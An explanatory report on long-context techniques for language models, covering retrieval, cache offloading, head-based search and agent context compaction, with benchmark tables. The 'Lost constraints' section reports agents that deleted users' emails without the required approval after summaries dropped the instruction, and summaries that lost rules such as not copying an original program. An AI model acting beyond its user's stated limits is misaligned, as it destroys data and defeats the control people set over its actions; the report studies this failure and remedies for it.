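Reading 10,000 retrieved tokens involves about 5 × 10⁷ pairs of tokens, 10,000 times fewer than reading a million. Total computation falls by less because the rest of the model's work falls only a hundredfold. For Llama 3 70B, the earlier estimates give 1.45 × 10¹⁸ operations for a million tokens and 1.53 × 10¹⁵ for 10,000, about 950 times fewer. The cache shrinks from 328 GB to 3.3 GB.

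Building the index requires processing the whole text once, but the model used is much smaller and compares each token only with others in the same passage. The same index is then used for every later question.

### Finding all the passages a question needs

The drawback of this saving is that the search can miss something, which becomes more likely when a question needs several facts, as with the ten lookups in the MiniMax example. If the search has a 90% chance of finding each needed passage, independently of the others, it finds all four passages for a four-passage question 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. To find all four 90% of the time, it would need a 97.4% chance of finding each one.

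Some of the passages are also harder to find than others. If someone asks where the director of a certain film was born, the passage about the film matches the question well. But the passage about the director's childhood may not mention the film, so a single search with the original question could easily miss it.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured how often retrieval misses needed facts on MultiHop-RAG, using questions that each need two to four facts from different articles in a set of 609 news articles. When the program returned ten passages of 256 tokens, they included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. A gap of about this size would arise if the search missed each fact independently. If every question needed three facts and the search found each 44% of the time, it would find at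 least one for 82% of questions and all three for 8%. If every question needed two facts, a search that found at least one for 82% of questions would find both for 33%.

### Questions that no search can target

Some questions are hard to answer from a few retrieved passages. If someone asks how many of 2,000 job applicants can weld, and the answer is 40, a search that returns ten résumés can find at most ten of them. Similarly, a novel may have no passage that states its main theme.

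*Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of over 13,000 such questions on about 2,000 real résumés. The questions ask for counts, highest or lowest values, and rankings, and 43% of them require more than 20 documents. The best existing retrieval method scored 1.51 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. The paper's own method retrieves whole résumés instead of passages, uses a model to discard irrelevant ones, and counts and sorts with ordinary programs. It scored 6.63 with Qwen2.5-14B, which is still very poor. A program could instead give the model every résumé in turn and combine its findings, which would avoid a long context but still require reading the whole collection.

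### Retrieval compared with reading everything

When a text fits into the context, a user can either retrieve passages from it or have the model read all of it. Early comparisons of the two methods gave conflicting results. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025) lists one study in which retrieval helped models with 70 billion weights at every context length, and another in which reading everything was consistently more accurate but cost more. In *U-NIAH* (2025), which tests the search for hidden facts, retrieval did better in most cases. Its advantage was clearest for small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and less certain for stronger ones.

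SagaScale gives a better picture of ordinary reading. It has 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels of up to a million tokens. A model wrote the questions with the help of plot summaries from online encyclopedias, and Du, Hu and colleagues removed any question that one of four leading models could answer without the book. They then compared a single search for three passages, up to eight such searches directed by the model, and the full text. These are the percentages of correct answers for models that accept a million tokens:

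| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |

With one search, all 12 models in the study scored between 43.5% and 52.3%, so the retrieved passages limited scores more than model quality did. The stronger models gained over 20 points when given the whole novel, while GPT-4.1 mini gained almost nothing. Retrieval was clearly better for models with context windows of 200,000 tokens or fewer, which scored below 15% on the full text because most of the novels didn't fit and counted as failures.

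The retrieval methods could return only a small part of each novel, however. One search returned 1,536 tokens, and eight searches could return at most 12,288, while the novels average over 250,000. Retrieving more text might have narrowed the gap.

Banerjee and colleagues tested newer models with 11 research papers per question. Each question identifies the right paper by an author's surname or a few words of its title. A paragraph from the middle of the paper usually contains neither, so a search can return a passage on the right topic from the wrong paper. GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all scored 5 to 13 points higher when given all 11 papers than with the better of two retrieval versions. With retrieval, they also declined to answer more of the questions that had an answer. Only 38 questions had an answer, so the lead is two to five questions. In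 a larger test with three open models and 200 questions, the lead was 7 to 24 points.

Banerjee and colleagues saw a larger gap on the news articles, where GPT-5 answered 86% of 50 questions correctly from long contexts and 60% from ten retrieved passages. However, the long contexts always included the needed articles and only 20 others, while the search had to cover all 609. They warn against treating this as a direct comparison.

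Smaller models can still do better with retrieval when the full text fits in their context window. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, gave Qwen2.5-7B either a full text or 2,048 tokens of it chosen by an embedding model and a reranker. The model scored higher with the full text at 32,000 tokens (71.9 against 67.0), but higher with retrieval at 128,000 tokens (61.8 against 55.8).

Stronger models have therefore changed the result for texts that fit into their context. In the tests on novels and research papers, the best models gained the most from having the whole text, though the test on research papers is small. *LongR* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning to use long contexts beat both single and repeated searches on LongBench v2, and suggests that selecting passages by similarity can leave out the context that connects the evidence.

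Retrieval remains the only option for collections like MegaMem's. It can also be the better choice when the answer lies in a few passages that a search can reliably find. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) stresses this condition. In Chroma's test on chat histories, every model did better when given only the relevant parts, which shows how much a perfect search would help.

### Moving the cache to cheaper memory

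With text retrieval, the model has to process the selected passages again, without the text that surrounded them. Cache offloading instead keeps the keys and values the model has already computed. The full KV cache stays in the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper than the GPU's, and a program loads only the entries needed for a query onto the GPU.

The connection between the two memories carries only about 60 GB per second, so loading Llama 3 70B's whole cache for a million tokens would take over five seconds for each token of output. The GPU therefore holds a small description of the keys, which the program uses to choose which entries to load, much as an indexer chooses entries inside an attention layer. As with sparse attention, a wrong choice affects only one step.

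Bocharnikov, Ermakov and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Offloading for Context-Intensive Tasks*, argue that earlier tests made offloading look better than it is, because most of them required only one or a few facts. They created Text2JSON, in which a model turns a text of about 20,000 tokens into 3 to 20 structured records, such as product specifications or details of films. The model has to find and copy many facts, although the text is fairly short. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B on that test and two others:

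| Method | Text2JSON | Many hidden facts, 128K tokens | Web page to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 91.3 | 98.9 | 50.5 |
| ShadowKV | 69.4 | 92.6 | 15.8 |
| ArkVale | 22.1 | 96.6 | 3.4 |
| LRQK | 88.0 | 98.6 | 8.8 |
| YAKV | 90.8 | 98.5 | 33.4 |

The last four methods load about 0.07 GiB per output token on average, compared with 9.4 GiB for the whole cache. ShadowKV and ArkVale divide the text into groups of neighbouring tokens and keep one summary of each group's keys on the GPU. LRQK keeps a shortened version of every key.

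Either the tasks need more entries than these methods load, or the methods load the wrong ones. To find out which, Bocharnikov and colleagues chose entries by their exact attention scores, which is too slow for practical use. This matched the full cache's accuracy with far fewer entries than the group summaries needed, so the summaries were often pointing to the wrong groups. ShadowKV also compresses its keys heavily, which caused further errors.

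YAKV is their own, simpler method. It keeps a copy of every key on the GPU, with each number rounded to about 2 bits. Storing one 16-bit average for every eight keys takes the same amount of memory, since it also works out to 2 bits per number, but YAKV doesn't average an important token's key with others. YAKV almost closed the gap on Text2JSON but still lost 17 points on converting web pages to tables.

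Offloading also helps the operator of a busy server more than it helps a single user. With prompts of 65,000 tokens, YAKV let one GPU serve 16 requests at once instead of one and raised the total output per second of Qwen3-30B-A3B 2.3-fold. But the time per token for each request rose from 54 to 380 milliseconds.

*MATCH* (Ma, Lo and colleagues, 2026) stores the text instead of old cache entries. While the model writes, *MATCH* searches the text for relevant passages and recomputes approximate keys and values for them. Sparse attention then reads these together with the recent tokens. A token ID takes about 4 bytes, whereas Llama 3 8B's cache takes 131,072 bytes per token. However, the model has to repeat some computation and needs extra training to use the approximate keys and values.

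### HeadMem

HeadMem searches text using the model's own retrieval heads, the attention heads that fetch facts from far back in the context. Ma, Wang and colleagues identified these heads by running 80 questions through the model and measuring how much each head attended to the answers. They kept the best 16 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and did not train or change the model.

The model then reads each document in separate chunks of 4,096 tokens, and the program stores only the keys that these heads use. It cuts each 128-number key into 32 pieces and replaces each piece with the closest of 256 standard patterns, so a key takes 32 bytes. The 16 heads share 14 sets of keys, so each token takes 448 bytes. When a question arrives, the model processes it without the documents, and the heads compare it with all the stored keys. The program picks the 2,048 best-matching tokens, and the model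 rereads their text in the original order before it answers.

The main test asks eight separate questions about each text, so that a memory built for one question is of little use:

| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| KVzip, keeping 2,048 entries | 57.1 | 8.5 |
| BM25 | 67.7 | 66.0 |
| Embedding model and reranker | 72.6 | 66.2 |
| HeadMem | 74.0 | 72.1 |
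| HeadMem combined with BM25 | 76.0 | 73.9 |

KVzip was the best of four eviction methods at 32,000 tokens, but like the others, it was almost useless at 128,000. Text search and HeadMem had the same reading budget of 2,048 tokens but chose those tokens after seeing the question. HeadMem beat the full cache at 128,000 tokens, but that length is at the limit of what this small model can handle. At 32,000 tokens, the full cache was well ahead.

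HeadMem does badly when the answer depends on a chain of statements. In one task, five statements pass a value from variable to variable, and the question names only the value. The heads mostly pick out tokens that also occur in the question, so they find the first statement, but the selected text never included all five. At 128,000 tokens, HeadMem scored 35.8. When Ma, Wang and colleagues put all five statements into the 2,048 tokens themselves, the model could follow the chain and scored 98.8, compared with 60.8 for the full cache.

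The method has some success when a question and its answer share no words. On NoLiMa it scored 34.8% at 8,000 tokens, against 9.0% for BM25 and 31.7% for the full cache, but its score fell to 5.5% at 128,000 tokens. On long chat histories, HeadMem with BM25 found more of the relevant messages than the embedding model did (87.5% against 80.8%), but its answers were no better (43.2% against 45.3%).

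Answering eight questions about a 128,000-token text took 21.7 seconds with the full cache, including the time to build it. It took 1.95 seconds with the embedding model and 1.63 seconds with a version of HeadMem that uses only two heads.

### Loading old entries into a fixed window

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, retrieves the original keys and values so that the model doesn't have to reread the text. A model normally can't use entries from much further back than the distances it was trained on, but a program can rotate an old key as if its token were closer to the question. Oskin found that the exact position assigned to a distant key hardly matters as long as it falls within the trained range. Mistral-7B found a hidden code in all 7,500 trials with altered positions.

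The model therefore works with the last 8,192 tokens in their true positions and 16,384 slots for older entries:

1. As a token leaves the recent window, the program moves its keys and values to main memory. A word index records unusual words and the sentences around their last 16 occurrences.
2. When a question arrives, the program looks up its unusual words and puts the entries for the matching sentences into the slots. Other recent text fills the slots that remain.
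3. Only then does the model process the question. In one test with similar facts competing, this order gave 53 correct answers out of 56. Loading the same entries just after the key word of the question gave none.
4. If the model writes an unusual word in its answer, the program fetches the sentences for that word too. The model then processes the question and the unfinished answer again.

With a million tokens, both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B found a single hidden code in all 100 texts. When a text held three similar codes, they found the right one in 99 and 100 cases. These tests suit the method, because the question repeats an unusual word from the sentence with the code. RULER gives a more mixed picture:

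| RULER task | Llama, 128K: fetching | Llama, 128K: full attention | Mistral, 32K: fetching | Mistral, 32K: full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several values for one key | 91.3 | 78.5 | 94.8 | 99.2 |
| Following variables | 62.0 | 82.2 | 78.2 | 88.8 |
| Most common words | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 26.6 |
| First question-answering task | 41.0 | 60.0 | 37.0 | 39.0 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 70.8 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 75.5 |

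On Llama, a plain window of the last 24,576 tokens averaged only 21.9, so the fetched entries account for most of the score. The losses are largest on chains of variables and counts over the whole text, where a search by words has little to match.

At 128,000 tokens, the method processed prompts 1.85 times as fast as the unmodified software and wrote answers about 1.65 times as fast. The stored entries for a million tokens filled 128.5 GiB of main memory. Oskin's tests suggest that compression could shrink the entries to less than a quarter of that size, but the working program doesn't compress them. It also can't handle DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention.

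Oskin also asked for the codes by description, without the unusual word. This is like asking about "the pet" when the text mentions only a cat. With full attention over 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B found none of 82 codes this way, although it found 77 when the question used the exact word. It partly helps to have the model name the thing before it gives the code, which also gives the index a word to look up. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's result from 13 to 61 out of 81 with full attention. With fetched entries, the model got about 50 right.

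## Agents that summarise and reread their own history

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and uses tools, such as a web search or a command line. After each step, a program called the scaffold adds the tool's result to the context and runs the model again. In a long session, some of this text must be removed, and most current products handle this in plain text, outside the attention layers. The scaffold may delete old tool results, or the model may summarise its work so far or save notes in files.

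### How tool results fill the context

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each adding 5,000 tokens to its context. The context ends at 500,000 tokens, but the model would process about 25 million in total if it reread the whole context at every step. A KV cache avoids this reprocessing, but each new token must still attend to all the earlier text.

*Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, shows how quickly an agent's context fills up. Its example agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compares eight synthetic review articles on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. After five model turns, the context held 335,279 tokens, of which 96.3% were the articles and 1.7% the agent's commentary. A model limited to 200,000 tokens would have stopped after the third turn. A model that accepts millions of tokens, such as Subquadratic's Savant, could hold a much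 longer session but would still have to find the relevant information in the old files.

### Clearing old tool results

The simplest remedy is to delete results that the agent could fetch again. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context editing*, the service starts clearing when a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, unless the developer sets another limit. It removes the oldest results first, keeps the three most recent, and replaces each deleted result with a short placeholder. The record of the tool call stays, so the model can see which files it opened and reopen them. The developer's program also keeps the full history. In a demonstration with three of the ageing articles, Isabella He cleared two and cut the prompt from 128,740 tokens to 43,060.

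Each cache entry depends on all the text before it, so when the scaffold clears a result in the middle of the prompt, the stored entries after that point become useless and the model has to process the text they covered again. Anthropic therefore lets developers set a minimum number of tokens to clear at once. Some cleared results are also hard to recover, because a web page may have changed or a test run may have taken hours.

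Anthropic reports that clearing improved performance by 29% on an internal test of agents that search for information, and cut token use by 84% in a 100-turn web search test. Outsiders can't check the 29% figure, but independent evidence also supports this method. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison on software repairs, in which hiding old tool outputs let agents solve as many tasks as summarising them did, and cost less.

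### Keeping or discarding the model's reasoning

Reasoning models also fill the context with their own reasoning, and the companies that build them have changed their minds about how long to keep it. DeepSeek's V3.2 kept its reasoning while it called tools but dropped it when the user sent a new message. If the user asked for a correction after twenty tool calls, the model had to work out again why it had done what it did. V4 keeps all its reasoning across user messages if the conversation contains tool calls, but otherwise still discards it at each new message. Anthropic lets developers keep the reasoning from all turns or only the latest few.

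How much an agent's old reasoning matters depends on the model. Salle and colleagues removed this reasoning before the agent summarised its session, then used PaperBench to measure how well the agent reproduced machine-learning papers. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall measurably.

### Compaction

Clearing can't shorten the dialogue itself. For that, most scaffolds use compaction:

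1. The context reaches a set limit, usually 90 to 95% of the model's maximum.
2. The scaffold asks the model to summarise the session.
3. The summary replaces the old messages.
4. The agent continues from the summary.

A summary written from one of Anthropic's default prompts should cover the task and its constraints, the current state, important discoveries (including failed approaches), next steps, and anything else worth keeping, such as the user's preferences. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends that the application request the summary, so that it can keep the latest turns word for word and continue working while the model writes. Alternatively, the service can compact the history automatically at a token limit. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, develops Inspect, software for testing models. Inspect uses a company's built-in compaction where it exists and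 a written summary otherwise.

When Isabella He turned on compaction for the ageing task, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced about 334,000 tokens. She searched the summary for six details and found all three main facts, such as the 18-day lifespan of a worm, but none of the three numbers from appendix tables. This was a single run, and the test was crude because any "18" in the summary counted as finding the lifespan, but this kind of loss is hard to avoid at a compression of 120 to 1.

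*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that, in tests of four models with 8 to 120 billion weights, the length of a session's summary hardly changed with the length of the input or the wording of the prompt.

 Summarising 200,000 tokens instead of 50,000 therefore leaves about a quarter of the space for each part of the session.

### Repeated summaries

The counting argument that shows the limits of a fixed-size state also applies to summaries. As *KVMem* (2026) notes, two different sessions can produce the same summary, so no summary can be relied on to answer every later question.

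A long session also needs many summaries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that each summary is both the agent's only record of the period it covers and the input to the next summary. If a fact has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. If ten such facts survive or are lost independently, the chance that all of them survive ten summaries is 0.6%. Summarising the full history afresh would avoid this accumulated loss, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the agent would then have to process the full history on every query.

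Salle and colleagues measured repeated loss in ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from a working copy and its manual. The task prompt sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After a compaction, the agent can see these rules only if the summary repeats them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the summaries:

| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share of rules kept |
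|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% |

The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. If each summary kept a rule with probability 0.69, only about 3% of the rules would be left after ten summaries, so the real losses slow down after the first. Differences between models probably explain part of this slowdown. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The last row is the least certain because few runs reached a 30th compaction.

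### Lost constraints

Losing a rule can do more harm than losing a fact, because the agent carries on without noticing. In February 2026, Meta's director of AI alignment said an agent had deleted emails from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on this incident. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails to delete and was instructed, "don't act until I tell you to". After the scaffold compacted the session at 100,000 tokens, the agent received a scripted user message such as "continue".

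In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction requiring approval. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session the summary had also described the task as deleting promotional emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that summaries in general can introduce errors as well as leave things out.

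Wang and colleagues then placed 15 different constraints in long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions. Summaries and simpler shortening methods kept only 17% of the constraints on average. Several conditions made a difference:

- In tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens, up to about 90% survived, and the share fell as the sessions grew.
- Constraints near the end of a session usually did better, probably because they stood closer to the request for a summary.
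- With one model and prompt, the words "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 9.1% to 22.0%.

The 17% figure may exaggerate the problem for ordinary users. Wang and colleagues joined an average of 128 separate conversations to make each 100,000-token chat, and a summary could reasonably treat an instruction from the first of them as out of date. They mostly tested small or medium-sized open models. But no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints from real software projects, in sessions that had not been joined together.

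Salle and colleagues found milder losses in sessions with real users. From 44 coding sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can recover much of what it is building from its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation. Chen and colleagues found that eviction can also drop instructions in system prompts, but there the instruction's position explained much of the loss.

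One remedy is to store constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any constraint into a list, which the scaffold attached to every summary. The list contained 90–95% of the constraints. On questions with two possible actions, the share of answers that obeyed the constraint rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Since the small model reads only user messages, it would miss a rule that the agent found in a project file.

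### Finished work, and going back to the original

Compaction can remove rules and still leave test scores unchanged. Salle and colleagues had agents compact their history at limits ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest limit, compared with two or fewer at the highest. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. The test covers only three papers, with two runs per setting, so it could easily miss small effects.

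Using a cheaper model to write the summaries is riskier. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell by 0.16. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell by 0.20, to less than half its previous level.

Saving the full history to disk makes compaction reversible in principle. Salle and colleagues tried this and put the file's location in each summary, but it brought no improvement, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell to about 0.24. A likely reason is that an agent looks for missing text only if it suspects a gap, and a summary that omits a rule gives no hint that the rule existed. Isabella He's agent also finished its comparison after compaction without reopening any of the eight articles, although all were still available.

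### Notes in files

An agent can also write notes as it works. Anthropic's memory tool gives the model commands to create, view, edit and delete files, and the developer decides where the files are stored. When a session nears the limit that triggers clearing, Anthropic's service warns the model so that it can save what it needs first. Anthropic reports that notes and clearing together improved performance on the internal search test by 39%, compared with 29% for clearing alone.

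Unlike a summary, the notes carry over to the next session. They can grow without limit, but the model sees only a limited part of them at the start. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its automatic notes, whichever is less. The model has to open the rest itself, much as a program searches for passages in an outside store.

People can check notes kept in plain text. A user who finds a wrong date can correct it, which nobody can do in a KV cache or a fixed-size state. OpenAI's compaction, however, returns an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a user can't check whether it preserves an instruction. The service may also return some messages unchanged, and in OpenAI's published example it returns the user's request word for word.

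### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid summarising the input at all. A Recursive Language Model (RLM) is an ordinary model in a scaffold that stores the long text as a variable in a Python session. The model writes code to search and split the text, and the code can call further models on the pieces. To count how many of 2,000 job applicants can weld, the question that defeated passage search, an RLM could work like this:

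1. The main model receives the question, the length of the text and a short excerpt. The résumés themselves stay in the variable.
2. It writes code that prints a few résumés, to learn their format. The scaffold cuts off long outputs.
3. It writes a loop that sends each résumé to another model, asks whether the applicant can weld, and stores the answers.
4. Ordinary code counts the positive answers and puts the total in a variable for the final result.

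The text never changes, so a bad search wastes time but deletes nothing. Code can assemble the answer from stored pieces, so the answer can also be longer than the model could write in one go. The main model's history still grows with each step. With a 272,000-token limit and 5,000 tokens per step, it could hold about 54 steps. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes one later implementation, in which the scaffold cuts each output at 20,000 characters and each call to another model can take about 500,000.

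Zhang and colleagues used four tasks. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about software projects. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions that require linking several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every line of a long list and combine the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it has to do this for pairs of lines. These are the scores with GPT-5, except where the table names another model:

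| Method | CodeQA (23K–4.2M tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6M–11M) | OOLONG (131K) | OOLONG-Pairs (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1, text in a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
| RLM without calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
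| RLM, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The documents for BrowseComp-Plus don't fit in GPT-5's context, which explains its score of zero. On the first two tasks, most of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the context. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than the one-level RLM when it could read the text from a file. Calls to other models help most when the answer depends on nearly every line, because code can count labels but can't assign them by meaning.

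Compaction's score of 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs is weak evidence about how well summaries work. The text is far shorter than GPT-5's context limit, and GPT-5 also scored 0.1 with the full text in its context. The compaction agent also used the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write its summaries, to reduce cost.

On BrowseComp-Plus, the one-level RLM cost an average of $0.99 per question, compared with $0.57 for compaction and an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for having GPT-5-mini read everything. On OOLONG, the RLM cost $0.43, about three times as much as GPT-5 alone. The typical run was cheaper than a direct call to GPT-5, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

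RLMs perform worse when the underlying model is weaker at programming. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, the CodeQA score fell from 66.0 with no calls to 44.0 with three levels of calls, and the OOLONG score fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors, which deeper calls repeat. Performance also depends on how the model first divides a task. On a set of short but difficult reasoning problems, running GPT-5.2 as an RLM raised its overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6. Hints on how to split the problems raised these scores to 65.6 and 32.0.

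A replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), confirms that one level of calls helps on complex tasks. Two levels lowered accuracy, as did using an RLM for simple searches. In one example, the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. These results are closer to those for Qwen3-Coder on OOLONG than to those for GPT-5, which gained from extra levels on the pairs task. The best depth seems to depend on both the model and the task.

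Training can reduce these errors. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 successful RLM runs by the larger Qwen model, on tasks unrelated to the four tests. Its scores as an RLM rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast.

### Models trained to write their own notes

A general-purpose model writes summaries without ever having learned which omissions will hurt later. Reinforcement learning can supply that lesson, because a reward for the final answer also favours the notes that led to it. MemAgent, one of the first systems of this kind, reads a long text while it maintains a memory of fixed length. Salle and colleagues list several others:

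- ReSum trains a separate model to write the summaries and trains the agent to continue from them.
- Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, includes summarising in the reinforcement learning of its Composer model.
- AgentFold learns to condense parts of its history as it works.

SelfCompact, from 2026, instead uses a scaffold that lets the model decide when and how to compact.

A fixed-length memory written in words holds very little information. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 hold at most 17,000 bits, about a fifteenth of the state of one linear attention head with 128 × 128 numbers. MemAgent therefore depends on choosing well what to keep, and it loses whatever it overwrites unless it reads the text again.

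The reward also determines what the model learns to write down. Salle and colleagues suspect that summaries tend to keep what an agent needs to continue, and lose rules because the agent can continue without them. Rewarding only finished tasks would not correct this. Training would also have to penalise broken rules, including those the user stated many summaries earlier.
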